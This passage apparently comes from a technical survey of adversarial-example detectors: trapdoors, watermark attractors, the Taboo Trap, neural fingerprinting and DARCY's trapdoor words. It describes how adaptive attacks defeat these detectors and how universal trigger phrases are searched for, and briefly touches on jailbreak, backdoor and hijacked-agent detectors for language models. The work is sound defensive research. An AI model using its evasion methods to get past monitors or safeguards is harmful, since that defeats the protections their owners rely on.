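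A baseline's results also depend on the model and the attack. When Yun and colleagues tested LID on CIFAR-10 with a deeper network, it reached an AUC of only 0.74 against FGSM and 0.68 against PGD, even with those attacks in its training data. The two tests also used different attack budgets (about 13 and 5 brightness levels), so they do not contradict each other, but the margins in the table may not be fixed properties of the detectors.

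The gap between trapdoors and LID was much wider when Shan and colleagues raised the confidence setting of the Carlini-Wagner attack, which controls how far the target label must lead the others. Raising it from the default of 0 to 50 cut LID's detection rate to below 2% on all four models. The trapdoor detector caught 97% to 100% of attacks at settings from 0 to 100, and every attack above 80. Shan and colleagues suggest that an attack set to high confidence is less likely to stop in a shallow dip of the loss and more likely to follow the strong shortcut that the trapdoor provides. A static attacker who raises the setting therefore makes the attack easier to detect.

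Bryniarski and colleagues confirmed part of the static result in 2021 with the original pretrained CIFAR-10 model. FGSM with a budget of 8 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 6%, and the trapdoor detector separated the attacks from ordinary images with an AUC of 0.994. However, the high detection rates depended on the attacker not knowing about the defense. Carlini had already reduced the basic version's AUC to 0.02 in the 2020 paper *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, using an attack designed to avoid the signature.

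### What a 5% false positive rate means in use

When attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even if the detection rate is high and attackers ignore the detector. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are attacks. A detector with a 97% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate catches 97 of the attacks but also flags about 50,000 of the 999,900 ordinary images. Its precision, the share of alarms that are real, is 0.19%, or about one in 516.

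The effect of false alarms depends on what happens to flagged images. If a person spends ten seconds on each, 50,000 false alarms take 139 hours to review. If the system rejects flagged images automatically, nobody has to review them, but the system refuses one ordinary image in twenty. This affects ordinary users more than the drop in accuracy from planting the trapdoors, which was at most 1.04 percentage points.

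For true alarms to outnumber false ones in this example, the false positive rate would have to be below about 0.01%. Shan and colleagues state detection rates only for false positive rates of 2% or higher, and a 2% rate would produce about 20,000 false alarms here. Under the rule of Yun and colleagues, setting a threshold for a 0.01% rate requires at least 9,999 ordinary images, or that many per label if each label has its own threshold. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images across all ten classes.

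Stefan Axelsson described this problem in 2000, long before trapdoors, for intrusion detection, the search for break-ins among ordinary computer activity. According to Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, most machine-learning detectors in the field still had false alarm rates of around one in a hundred, with rare exceptions near one in a thousand. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends reporting precision along with the detection rate and discussing how much work the false alarms create.

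A detector with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes detectors for language-model agents that an attacker has taken over. One had an AUC of 0.936, but when 2% of cases were attacks, only 24% of its alarms were real. That attack rate is 200 times the rate in the example above.

The best threshold therefore depends on how often attacks occur. Yun and colleagues calculated the share of all inputs that a system handles correctly. They counted an ordinary image as correct if the classifier labels it properly and the detector accepts it, and an attack as correct if the classifier resists it or the detector flags it. With their own detector and FGSM attacks, when 1% of inputs were attacks, the system handled 91.6% of inputs correctly at a 1% false positive rate and 88.6% at a 5% rate. When half the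 inputs were attacks, it handled 81.6% correctly at the 1% rate and 90.0% at the 5% rate. The detector caught 58% of the attacks at the 1% rate and 87% at the 5% rate. This calculation gives both errors the same weight, so an owner who considers a missed attack much worse than a rejected image might accept the extra false alarms.

### When ordinary inputs change

The percentile rule controls the false positive rate only while ordinary inputs resemble the calibration images. If a camera gets dirty or users start sending different kinds of pictures, the ordinary scores may shift while the threshold stays fixed. In the three-neuron example, suppose fog changes the ordinary input's activations from (4, 3, 0) to (4, 1, 3). Their cosine similarity to the signature rises from 0.48 to 0.94, so the detector flags the input even though nobody has attacked it.

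Yun and colleagues measured this drift with their layer-based detector. They set its threshold to give a 5% false positive rate on normal CIFAR-10 images, applied it to altered images, and then recalibrated it on ordinary images with the same alteration.

| Change to ordinary images | False positive rate with the old threshold | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| Brightness | 5.2% | 5.4% |
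| Blur | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Noise | 35.0% | 5.2% |
| Pixelation | 78.8% | 4.9% |

Mild changes had little effect, but pixelation made the detector flag almost four in five images. A stricter threshold is not necessarily safer. In a separate test, random noise of up to 32 brightness levels raised the flagging rate from 5% to 17.5% at one threshold and from 1% to 12.4% at a stricter one, a much larger proportional increase.

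Natural differences between datasets can have a similar effect. *USAD* (2026) presents a detector that judges batches of images, and reports that a threshold calibrated on CIFAR-10 can be sensitive to the harmless differences in CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of the same kinds of photograph. It proposes setting the threshold on the shifted images, so that it allows for the variation the owner considers acceptable.

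The same problem occurs with text. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) examined detectors that use a language model's internal signals to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round the model's safety training. They set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on a curated set of instructions. On harmless prompts from real users, one detector's false positive rate was between 12% and 27%, depending on the language model. Recalibrating on real prompts controlled false alarms better, but it also revealed that the detectors missed most attacks of some kinds, even where the AUC was high. *SpecGuard* (2026) reports a similar problem with a detector of backdoors in language models. In four kinds of text, inputs with the trigger still scored differently from ordinary ones, but the ordinary scores varied from one kind to another, so a threshold chosen on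 one kind could be badly wrong on another.

None of these detectors uses a trapdoor, so the figures do not measure how far a trapdoor's false positive rate would drift. It would probably drift too, because a trapdoor's threshold also comes from a fixed sample of ordinary scores. But the owner still has the trapdoor pattern, so when conditions change they can stamp it on new images and record a fresh signature without retraining the model.

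Recalibrating on live inputs has its own risk, because the sample may contain attacks. The effect is negligible if one input in 10,000 is an attack. But if 3% of the sample were an attacker's inputs, all with very high scores, a threshold set to flag 5% of the sample would flag only about 2% of the ordinary inputs. The threshold would be higher than the owner intended, so more attacks would score below it and be missed.

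## Planting attractors, quiet neurons or trained responses instead

An attack starts from an ordinary image, and a trapdoor's training loss does not control the gradient's direction there. Three designs from 2018 to 2020 plant other artefacts. Attractors change the gradient that an attack follows, the Taboo Trap keeps neuron activations within limits, and neural fingerprinting trains the network to respond in a set way to small, secret changes to its input.

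The test results below come from the inventors of each method, and such results have often been too favourable. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen published defences, even though the inventors had already tested each one against attacks designed to defeat it.

### Attractors from a watermark decoder

Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020), in *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*, define an attractor as a point *x*<sub>0</sub> in input space towards which the attacker's objective slopes from all around it. For every input *x* in a surrounding region called the basin,

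$$\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y_t),\; x_0-x\big)\ge 1-\mu$$

*L* is the attacker's objective for class *t*, *x*<sub>0</sub> − *x* is the direction from the input to the attractor, and μ is the tolerated deviation. The definition constrains the gradient directly, so an attack that follows the gradient within the basin moves toward the attractor. Training a trapdoor does not constrain the gradient directly, and Zhang and colleagues built a model with a trapdoor that ordinary attacks would miss.

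They took their attractors from digital watermarking, which hides a message in an image by slightly changing its pixels. A watermark decoder measures how strongly an image matches each possible message. Because a good watermark barely alters an image, every image has watermarked versions nearby, and the decoder's output rises as the image gets closer to one of them.

The owner assigns one message to each class and adds the decoder's output *W*(*x*) to the classifier's output *C*(*x*):

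$$M(x)=\frac{C(x)+W(x)}{|C(x)+W(x)|}$$

An attacker who raises the total score for "bird" tends to raise the correlation with the "bird" watermark too.

The decoder in the main tests uses quantization index modulation. Each message has one bit per pixel value. With a step size of 64, brightness levels 32 and 160 stand for 0, and 96 and 224 stand for 1. A pixel at level 100 is 4 levels from the nearest value for 1 and 60 from the nearest value for 0. The decoder computes a weighted sum of these distances over the image, and a smaller sum gives a higher correlation.

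Zhang and colleagues used step sizes of 3 and 128 together. Levels for the same bit are two steps apart, so with a step size of 3, almost every pixel is at most 3 away from the value it needs. An attack with a budget of 8 can therefore easily reach attractors for every class. The step size of 128 gives broader slopes, which are meant to catch attacks that smooth out the fine slopes by averaging the gradient.

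The decoder can influence attacks without changing ordinary labels because its output is small but changes quickly. For example, a rise of 0.05 over 3 brightness levels is steeper than a rise of 0.9 over 100 levels. On 10,000 MNIST digits, Zhang and colleagues found that the classifier had a much larger output than the decoder but a much smaller gradient. The combined gradient had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the direction to the nearest attractor.

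They also measured the effect on attacks that use only the final label. Such attacks depend on the share of nearby images that get each label, and the gradient of that share had a cosine above 0.1 for more than half the digits. This pull is weak but stronger than chance, since two random directions in a 784-pixel image typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value.

### How the watermark raises an alarm

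The detector flags an input if its highest watermark correlation is above one threshold, its lowest is below another, or the correlations vary too much. A targeted attack tends to raise one correlation, and an untargeted attack tends to lower the one for the true class. Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds by testing on ordinary and adversarial images, whereas setting a trapdoor's threshold requires only ordinary ones.

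Suppose a truck image gets classifier scores of 0.90 for "truck" and 0.10 for "bird", and a watermark correlation of 0.10 for each. Adding the score and correlation for each class gives 1.00 and 0.20, so the label is "truck". An attack changes the classifier scores to 0.55 and 0.45 and the correlations to 0.04 and 0.20. The sums are now 0.59 and 0.65, so the label is "bird", but a detector with a correlation threshold of 0.15 would flag the image because its "bird" correlation is 0.20.

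The classifier's own scores are still highest for "truck", so the owner can recover the original label. For an untargeted attack, the owner instead picks the class with the lowest watermark correlation. On CIFAR-10, recovery gave the right label for 99.1% of detected examples from DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly estimates the nearest decision boundary and steps towards it. For a targeted attack that changes a few pixels by a large amount, the figure was only 10.9%.

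### Eighteen attacks on the attractor model

Zhang and colleagues tested ten untargeted and eight targeted attacks, counting an attack as successful only if it fooled the model and escaped detection. Adding the decoder reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 99.3% to 98.9% on MNIST and from 90.1% to 90.0% on CIFAR-10.

DeepFool fooled the CIFAR-10 model on 99.5% of images, but the detector caught 98.1% of those examples at a 5% false positive rate. The attack therefore succeeded undetected on 1.9% of images (0.995 × 0.019). The attractors hardly stopped DeepFool from finding adversarial examples, so nearly all the protection came from detection. On MNIST, the attractors stopped the attack much more often, and DeepFool fooled the model on only 22.3% of images.

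For comparison, DeepFool's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 90.8% with LID, 98.5% with feature squeezing and 78.5% with MagNet. These figures came from DEEPSEC, a testing platform whose results were already in dispute. The comparison also depends on the attack, because LID caught every example from several others.

The table gives overall success rates for six of the eighteen attacks on CIFAR-10. The middle column is for an attacker who can see the label the system recovers after detecting an attack and tries to make that label wrong. The last column is for a version of the model that hides the decoder.

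| Attack | Attacker ignores the detector | Attacker sees the recovered label | Decoder hidden in the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0% | 6.3% | 2.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.3% | 10.4% | 1.0% |
| DeepFool | 1.9% | 3.3% | 38.5% |
| One perturbation for all images | 4.9% | 28.1% | 0.1% |
| Targeted FGSM with averaged gradients | 10.4% | 27.6% | 20.9% |
| OptMargin | 18.1% | 22.7% | 29.9% |

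OptMargin looks for adversarial examples that stay misclassified after small random changes. DeepFool's increase from 1.9% to 3.3% was among the smallest, so it makes the defence look good against a better-informed attacker. That attacker was also fairly weak, since they could see the recovered label but did not use a loss function to keep the watermark correlations within limits.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a 0.5% false positive rate. DeepFool's success rate barely changed, at 2.0%, but the targeted attack with averaged gradients succeeded 18.9% of the time, up from 10.4%.

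### Separating the decoder from the classifier

The combined model joins two networks, a classifier and a decoder, by addition. An attacker who can read its structure can remove the decoder and compute attacks on the classifier alone. The attractors would then have no effect on the gradient, and Zhang and colleagues expect such attacks to succeed about as often as attacks on an unprotected model.

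Their remedy hides the decoder in the classifier's weights by having the two share every layer except the last. The owner alternates between training the shared layers with one final layer to classify images and training them with a second final layer to recognise watermarks. Each final layer has an extra output for inputs that belong to the other task.

After training, the owner adds the weights of the two final layers and removes the extra output. This works because the final layers have no activation function. If *s* is the activation vector from the shared layers and *A* and *B* are the two weight matrices, then

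$$As+Bs=(A+B)s$$

Suppose the weights for "bird" are (2, −1) in the first final layer and (0.5, 0.3) in the second. The finished model contains only their sum, (2.5, −0.7), which many other pairs would also give. Zhang and colleagues knew of no effective attack that could separate the two layers' weights, but suspected one might exist.

Hiding the decoder reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 89.1% and made detection worse against some attacks. DeepFool's success rate rose to 38.5%. Zhang and colleagues report that an extra threshold on the gap between class probabilities would cut this to zero. But DeepFool stops just past a decision boundary, where the gap is small, so an attacker could probably evade this rule by pushing the image a little further past the boundary.

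The hidden decoder uses spread-spectrum watermarking, which compares each pixel with a single value, and it does not combine fine and broad slopes. To test the effect, Zhang and colleagues modified PGD to average its gradients over earlier steps and over random nearby images. At a 0.5% false positive rate, this attack succeeded on 24.3% of CIFAR-10 images with the separate decoder and on 46.2% with the hidden one. The attacker did not need to know any of the watermark messages.

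Attractors also have little effect on attacks computed on another model. Zhang and colleagues trained substitute models on CINIC-10, a dataset with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. FGSM examples from these models succeeded 76.1% of the time on an unprotected classifier and 73.3% on the one with hidden attractors. They cut the rate to 12.6% by adding a second, adversarially trained classifier and flagging any input on which the two disagreed, so the improvement came from the second classifier rather than the attractors.

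An owner can also give different copies of a model different attractors, so that an attack may show which copy the attacker used.

### Keeping neurons quiet on ordinary images

An owner can also train a model so that its neurons stay below a limit on ordinary images, then flag any input that pushes a neuron above that limit. Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues designed this method in *The Taboo Trap* (2018) for cheap devices with little spare computing power.

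The owner runs the training images through the network and records the largest activation in each layer for each image. A chosen percentile of these maxima becomes the layer's limit, α<sub>*l*</sub>. The owner then trains the network with a penalty for activations that reach the limit:

$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\sum_{n=1}^{B} f(A_n),\qquad f(A_n)=\sum_{l}\sum_{i}\mathbf{1}\big[a_{n,l,i}\ge\alpha_l\big]$$

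*L*<sub>task</sub> is the ordinary classification loss, *B* is the number of images in a training batch, and *A<sub>n</sub>* is the set of all activations for image *n*. The function *f* counts the activations at or above their limits, and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

The penalty as written has a practical problem, because a small change in an activation usually leaves the count unchanged and the gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. Shumailov and colleagues write that they minimise the values of the excessive activations, which suggests that the working version penalised their size. The printed alarm rule also flags any input with a count of zero or more, which would be every input, but the description makes clear that at least one activation must exceed its limit.

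Training lowers the network's normal activations rather than just recording them. Some tests set the limit at the first percentile, which about 99% of the training images would have exceeded in the original network. The network has to learn to classify images with smaller activations, which leaves a range of values that only unusual inputs should reach.

The table gives detection rates from 2018 for adversarial examples that fooled the classifier. The false positive rate was below 1%, and the attacks were not designed to evade the detector.

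| Attack | LeNet-5 on MNIST | M-CifarNet on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, about 5 brightness levels | 7% | 4% | 1% |
| FGSM, about 10 levels | 27% | 6% | 16% |
| FGSM, about 26 levels | 88% | 64% | 92% |
| PGD, up to about 18 levels | 63% | 79% | 94% |
| DeepFool, 5 steps | 14% | 3% | 5% |

The method caught large, crude changes but missed most small ones. Small changes probably disturb the activations less, which would explain why DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that works, usually escaped detection. With a budget of 8 levels, which falls between the first two rows, FGSM would also have escaped most of the time.

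Shumailov and colleagues accept that attacks which repeatedly refine an image can break the defence. They aimed to stop large numbers of attacks that need little computation, without slowing the device. In their comparison on MNIST, the Taboo Trap needed no extra multiplications, while MagNet's detector increased the classifier's computation by 20%. SafetyNet, which feeds activation patterns to a second classifier, added about 22 to 36 times the original computation.

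In that comparison, the Taboo Trap caught 99% of FGSM examples, about as many as the other detectors. But the attack could make large changes to each pixel, up to 0.8 of the full range, or 204 brightness levels. Against DeepFool, the Taboo Trap caught 14%, while MagNet caught all the examples and SafetyNet caught 82% to 92%.

Shumailov and colleagues treat the choice of neurons and limits as a secret key, which the owner can vary between products. One version restricted only the first layer. Another allowed activations from 0 to 1, 2 to 3 and 4 to 5 in every layer, so the detector would flag a value of 1.5. On MNIST, the detection rate for PGD varied from 61% to 94% across three keys, so an owner has to test each one. No key caught more than 12% of DeepFool examples.

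The key may also be hard to hide from an attacker who has the model's weights. The attacker could run ordinary images through the network, record the highest activations, and use them to estimate the limits. They could then add a penalty for exceeding those limits, which would give them a smooth objective to optimize. A new key would stop attacks fitted to the old one, but the owner would have to retrain the network.

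### Guarantees in place of measured detection rates

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Certifiable Adversarial Sample Detection*, extended the idea to the Certifiable Taboo Trap, which offers mathematical guarantees. Their abstract says these guarantee detection of adversarial inputs under certain conditions. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), every input the system flags is certain to be adversarial, but other adversarial inputs may get through.

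On that reading, a detector that never raised an alarm would satisfy the guarantee, so the owner still needs to measure how many attacks their detector misses.

The 2026 method works on classifiers that are already trained and gives the opposite guarantee. It refuses every adversarial example within a given L2 budget but also refuses some ordinary images. A detector that refused every image would meet this guarantee, so the method's usefulness depends on its false positive rate.

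### Training responses to secret probes

Dathathri, Zheng and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples using Neural Fingerprinting*, add small fixed changes, or probes, to an image and check how the network's output changes. They train the network to respond to each probe in a set way around ordinary images. An adversarial example lies away from those images, so the network should respond differently.

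A fingerprint is a pair consisting of a probe Δ*x<sup>i</sup>* and the response Δ*y<sup>i,j</sup>* that the network should give for an image of class *j*. The response is the change in the logits *h* after scaling them to a total length of 1:

$$F(x,\Delta x^i)=\varphi(x+\Delta x^i)-\varphi(x),\qquad \varphi(x)=\frac{h(x)}{\|h(x)\|}$$

Without the scaling, the network could produce large responses simply by increasing its weights. The training loss adds the squared errors over all *N* probes to the classification loss *L*<sub>0</sub>. For an image of true class *k*, it is

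$$L_0(x,y)+\alpha\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|F(x,\Delta x^i)-\Delta y^{i,k}\right\|_2^2$$

When an input arrives, the detector compares its responses with the trained pattern for each class:

$$D_j(x)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left\|F(x,\Delta x^i)-\Delta y^{i,j}\right\|_2$$

It accepts the input if *D<sub>j</sub>* is at or below a threshold τ for at least one class.

For example, a network might have the classes truck, bird and ship, a single probe and a threshold of 0.3. The trained response for trucks is (−0.75, 0.25, 0.25). An ordinary truck image produces (−0.70, 0.20, 0.28), at a distance of about 0.08, so the detector accepts it. An altered truck image that the classifier labels "bird" produces (−0.10, −0.20, 0.15). Its distances from the trained responses for truck, bird and ship are 0.80, 0.66 and 1.07, so the detector flags it.

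The rule accepts an input that matches the pattern for any class, even if that class differs from the assigned label. An altered image of a truck labelled "bird" would pass if the network still responded to it as a truck. Checking only the pattern for the assigned label would prevent this.

For CIFAR-10, Dathathri and colleagues used 30 probes, each of which changed every pixel value by a random amount smaller than one brightness level. In the simplest version, the true class's scaled logit should fall by 0.75 and the other nine should each rise by 0.25. If those nine logits are equal and the true class's logit starts above zero, the scaling allows this exact response only when the true class's logit falls from 0.97 to 0.22 and the others rise from 0.07 to 0.32.

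The true class would then drop from first place to last. A network that learned the response perfectly would misclassify an ordinary image with an invisible probe added, so anyone who discovered a probe might be able to use it as a trigger. The detector could still flag that image, because training does not determine how the network responds to small changes in an image that already contains a probe.

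Dathathri and colleagues explain the choice of probes using a two-class linear classifier. Suppose ordinary images of each class lie between 2 and 10 units from the boundary. A probe that moves an image 2 units towards the boundary should not change its label, and one that moves it 10 units should. These probes can therefore reveal an input that is closer to the boundary than ordinary images are, or farther from it.

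An attack that crosses the boundary and stops 0.5 units beyond it would therefore fail the test, but one that continues to 3 units would pass, because ordinary images also lie at that distance. The probes also cannot detect movement parallel to the boundary. For deep networks, which have curved boundaries, Dathathri and colleagues used random probes and relied on experiments.

### An informed attack on neural fingerprints

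In 2018, Dathathri and colleagues tested their fingerprint detector on CIFAR-10 against attackers who had the model's weights but ignored the fingerprints. Its AUC was between 0.989 and 0.9996 for five attacks, compared with 0.82 to 0.93 for LID. They searched for the best number and size of probes, although other settings also gave high scores. The main results give only AUC, so they do not show the detection rate at a low false positive rate.

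A better-informed attacker knew how the owner drew the fingerprints but not their values. This attacker sampled new fingerprints at every step and tried to satisfy them on average. After 50,000 steps on 100 test images, the detector still had an AUC of 1.00.

That test did not include an attempt to recover the fingerprints from the weights. Dathathri and colleagues argue that guessing them is impractical because, even if each entry of the responses could take only two values, there would be 2<sup>*NK*</sup> combinations for *N* probes and *K* classes, or 2<sup>300</sup> for 30 probes and ten classes. But an attacker with the weights may not have to guess, since they could use gradients to search for small changes that produce the same response in many ordinary images.

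Dathathri and colleagues then gave the attacker the fingerprints. Standard attacks with an added fingerprint loss did little damage, and the AUC stayed at 0.95 or above. The two parts of the attack's loss kept oscillating, so progress on one often undid progress on the other.

They fixed this by adjusting the weights of the two parts during the attack. If *d* is the altered image's fingerprint loss minus the original image's, the new attack minimises

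$$10^{d}L_{\text{fp}}+0.1^{d}L_{\text{adv}}$$

where *L*<sub>fp</sub> is the fingerprint loss and *L*<sub>adv</sub> is the loss for misclassification. At *d* = 0, both parts have a weight of 1. At *d* = 1, the fingerprint loss has 100 times the weight of the misclassification loss, so the attack concentrates on avoiding the alarm. At *d* = −1, the ratio is reversed.

The new attack reduced the AUC to about 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Its budget was 8 brightness levels, compared with about 13 for the bounded attacks that the detector had caught. The detector's earlier high scores against informed attackers therefore depended on those attacks being poorly optimised, as did the early success of the randomised detector that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017.

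*Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection* (2024) describes a later method with a similar name. The method uses small, randomly chosen sets of neurons in an existing network to predict whether an input is adversarial, and does not plant a response. According to the paper, a single, straightforward predictor would not be enough, because an attacker could add its output to the attack's objective.

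### Comparing the planted artefacts

Each method needs a different secret and puts its costs in a different place.

| | Trapdoor | Attractors | Taboo Trap | Neural fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner plants | A pattern that leads to a protected label | Nearby points with a strong watermark for each class | Limits on neuron activations | Set responses to small probes |
| What the detector measures | Similarity to the neuron signature | Correlation with each class's watermark | Whether any activation breaks its limit | Distance from the trained responses |
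| What must stay secret | The pattern, signature and detector | The messages and the split between decoder and classifier | The chosen neurons and limits | The probes and responses |
| Training cost | Training on stamped images | None for a separate decoder, new training for a hidden one | Training with an activation penalty | Training on every probe |
| Cost per input | One comparison | Running a small decoder | Comparing activations with limits | One extra run of the classifier per probe |

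Neural fingerprinting takes by far the most computation to run. Dathathri and colleagues say the number of runs is proportional to the number of probes times the number of classes. But all classes share the same probes, so an efficient version needs one run for the original image and one for each probe, which is still 31 runs per image with 30 probes. Training also takes about 31 runs per image if every update uses all the probes.

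A separate attractor decoder is the easiest artefact to replace after a leak, because the owner can change the messages without retraining the classifier. New trapdoors, activation limits or fingerprints all require retraining the network. A separate decoder suits a service that keeps its model on its own servers. If the owner distributes the model, attackers can remove the decoder, and hiding it requires the more compute-intensive training.

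The published detection results can't be ranked fairly because the methods faced different attacks on different networks. The closest comparison is DeepFool on CIFAR-10 with an attacker who ignored the detector. The separate attractor decoder let 2.0% of attacks through at a 0.5% false positive rate, while the Taboo Trap on ResNet-18 missed 95% of successful attacks at a false positive rate below 1%. Attractors have better evidence of resisting small, carefully optimised changes. The Taboo Trap makes more sense on a device that lacks the resources to run another detector and mainly faces crude attacks.

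## Planting trapdoor words in a text classifier

An attacker can add words to a text, but can't change a word by a tiny amount as they could a pixel's brightness. A universal trigger is a single short phrase that pushes a classifier towards a chosen label when added to almost any text. DARCY, a defence from 2021, adapts the image trapdoor to this threat by planting words that an attacker searching for such phrases should find.

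### One phrase for every text

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, defined the attack as a search for the phrase *s* that gives the lowest average loss for the target label *y*<sub>t</sub> over many texts *x*:

$$\min_{s}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(\theta,\,s\oplus x,\,y_t)\big]$$

The symbol ⊕ means joining the phrase to the text. A classifier stores each word as an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and words with similar uses usually have similar embeddings. The search starts from a neutral phrase such as "the the the" and repeatedly replaces words, using the gradient with respect to each word's embedding to estimate which replacement would lower the loss most.

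For a classifier of film reviews, the search produced "zoning tapping fiennes". Adding this phrase to the start of positive reviews cut the model's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word cut it to 46%, and ten words to 13%. Wallace and colleagues had excluded sentiment words, so the phrase did not work simply by making the reviews more negative.

The attacker needs the model's gradients only during the search. Afterwards, anyone can paste the phrase into a text, and it often works on other models too. In a test where models judged whether one sentence follows from another, single words found using two models reduced a third model's accuracy from about 91% to 1% or less on pairs where one sentence does follow from the other.

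A filter for odd wording might catch "zoning tapping fiennes", but *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers that look natural to people. Even odd phrases can be easy to overlook in a long text. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2021) tested a three-word trigger on a fake-news detector that was 75% accurate. The trigger cut its accuracy to 5% on real news and 16% on fake news. When 78 people rated articles for readability from 1 to 10, the trigger lowered the average rating by at most 0.7 points.

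### Searching for trapdoor words

DARCY's first step is to choose *K* trapdoor words for each label. Le and colleagues look for three properties:

- **Fidelity.** Adding the word to texts from other classes should move the model's output away from what is typical of those classes. "Awful" would be a poor trapdoor for the positive label, because training would have to overcome the word's existing meaning.
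- **Robustness.** Each label needs several words, because an informed attacker may find a single strong trapdoor and avoid it.
- **Class-awareness.** Words that protect the same label should have similar embeddings, and words that protect different labels should have dissimilar ones. Otherwise, the model could confuse two trapdoors that lead to different labels.

The owner first trains the model for one pass through the data, so that it has roughly learned each class but can still learn new associations. The search then adds one trapdoor word per label in each round. For each label, it lists words close to those already chosen, removes any that are close to another label's trapdoors, and tests a random sample of about 300. It adds each candidate to texts from the other classes and averages the model's last-layer outputs. It keeps the word whose average is least similar to the typical outputs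 of those classes.

Suppose the owner wants to protect the positive label. If negative reviews with "cherry" added have a cosine similarity of 0.7 to ordinary negative reviews, and those with "table" added have a similarity of 0.9, the search ranks "cherry" higher. The search is greedy because it keeps the best word from each round without checking whether another combination would work better.

Unlike the image trapdoor, which uses random patterns, the text trapdoor uses words with high fidelity. These words already push the model slightly towards the protected label, and training strengthens that effect. When Le and colleagues chose words at random and trained on many trapdoored texts, a recurrent network sometimes lost much of its ordinary accuracy.

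Some of the published words fit the fidelity criterion poorly. On one dataset, the trapdoors for the positive label include "hard-to-swallow" and "as-nasty", and those for the negative label include "well-made". These hyphenated words are rare, so the model may have learned little about their meaning after one pass. Le and colleagues warn that the search could pick words that reflect social biases in the data, and recommend extra constraints to prevent this.

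### Training the model and the detector

In the second step, the owner plants the words much as for an image trapdoor, by adding them to copies of a sample of texts from other classes and giving these copies the protected label. The training loss is again a weighted sum of the losses on the original data and the trapdoored copies. The trapdoor ratio ε is the number of copies divided by the number of texts from other classes. With 4,000 negative reviews and ε = 0.1, the owner would make 400 copies labelled "positive". Le and colleagues found that a ratio of up to 0.15 generally worked well. A much higher ratio could make the detector memorise the exact trapdoor words instead of recognising words with similar meanings.

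The third step trains a second classifier, *G*, to estimate the probability that a text contains a universal trigger. It sees only the first classifier's last-layer output *F*\*(*x*). If *x* is an ordinary text and *x*′ is a trapdoored one, its training loss is

$$\sum -\log\big(1-G(F^*(x))\big)-\log G(F^*(x'))$$

The paper swaps *G* and 1 − *G* in the two terms, which conflicts with its description of *G* as the probability of a trigger. One detector covers all the labels, whereas the image method stores a signature and a threshold for each label.

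The owner needs this detector because an attack may find words that are near the trapdoor without matching it. Suppose the trapdoor for "positive" is "queen gambit", and an attacker's search ends at "bishop opening". The attacker submits "bishop opening the plot drags and the jokes fall flat". A string match for the planted words would miss this input, but the new words have embeddings similar to those of the trapdoor, so they may have a similar effect on the classifier.

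Suppose the last layer gives one score for "negative" and one for "positive". Trapdoored reviews score around (−2.0, 6.0), and ordinary positive reviews score around (−1.0, 2.5). If an attacked review scores (−1.8, 5.5), the detector can flag it because it is close to the trapdoored reviews. If the attacker finds a phrase that makes the review score (−0.9, 2.4), the review still gets the positive label, but the detector is unlikely to flag it because it is close to the ordinary positive reviews.

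### Results against attackers who ignored the trapdoors

Le and colleagues used four datasets. Movie Reviews and the larger Sentiment Treebank contain positive and negative film reviews, Subjectivity contains opinions and factual statements, and AG News contains news articles on four topics. They protected a convolutional network (CNN) and a recurrent network (RNN), each with about 6 million weights, and BERT, a pretrained language model with 109 million.

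The table gives the detection rates from 2021 with five trapdoor words per label, and false positive rates in brackets. The attacker did not know about the trapdoors.

| Dataset | RNN | CNN | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 99.5% (1.0%) | 100% (1.1%) | 100% (4.0%) |
| Subjectivity | 96.0% (1.2%) | 100% (1.5%) | 100% (6.2%) |
| Sentiment Treebank | 100% (0.8%) | 99.3% (2.4%) | 100% (1.6%) |
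| AG News | 99.8% (6.8%) | 100% (11.0%) | 95.4% (0.1%) |

The paper's text gives an average false positive rate below 1%, but these twelve rates average about 3%. At the highest rate, 11.0%, the system would flag about one in nine ordinary news articles.

The paper's AUC values add little to this. For the RNN and CNN, they match the average of the detection rate and the share of ordinary texts that pass, which suggests that Le and colleagues calculated AUC from the detector's yes-or-no decisions. If so, the values do not show how the detector would perform at a stricter threshold.

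Accuracy on ordinary texts changed little. Le and colleagues report an average gain of 0.34% in the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of each class that the model finds. However, their full results suggest an average loss of about 0.4 points, with changes ranging from a gain of 1.5 to a loss of 1.8, if the F1 scores listed with the rival detectors come from models without trapdoors.

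The most informative baseline is a detector that uses no planted words. To build it, the owner attacks their own model several times and trains a detector on the triggers they find. It detected 87.5% to 99.6% of attacks on three datasets, so planting words improved detection there only moderately. On Sentiment Treebank, it detected only 37% to 68%. Le and colleagues suggest that models trained on this dataset have many natural weaknesses, and that the owner's attacks found only some of them.

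### Tests against better-informed attackers

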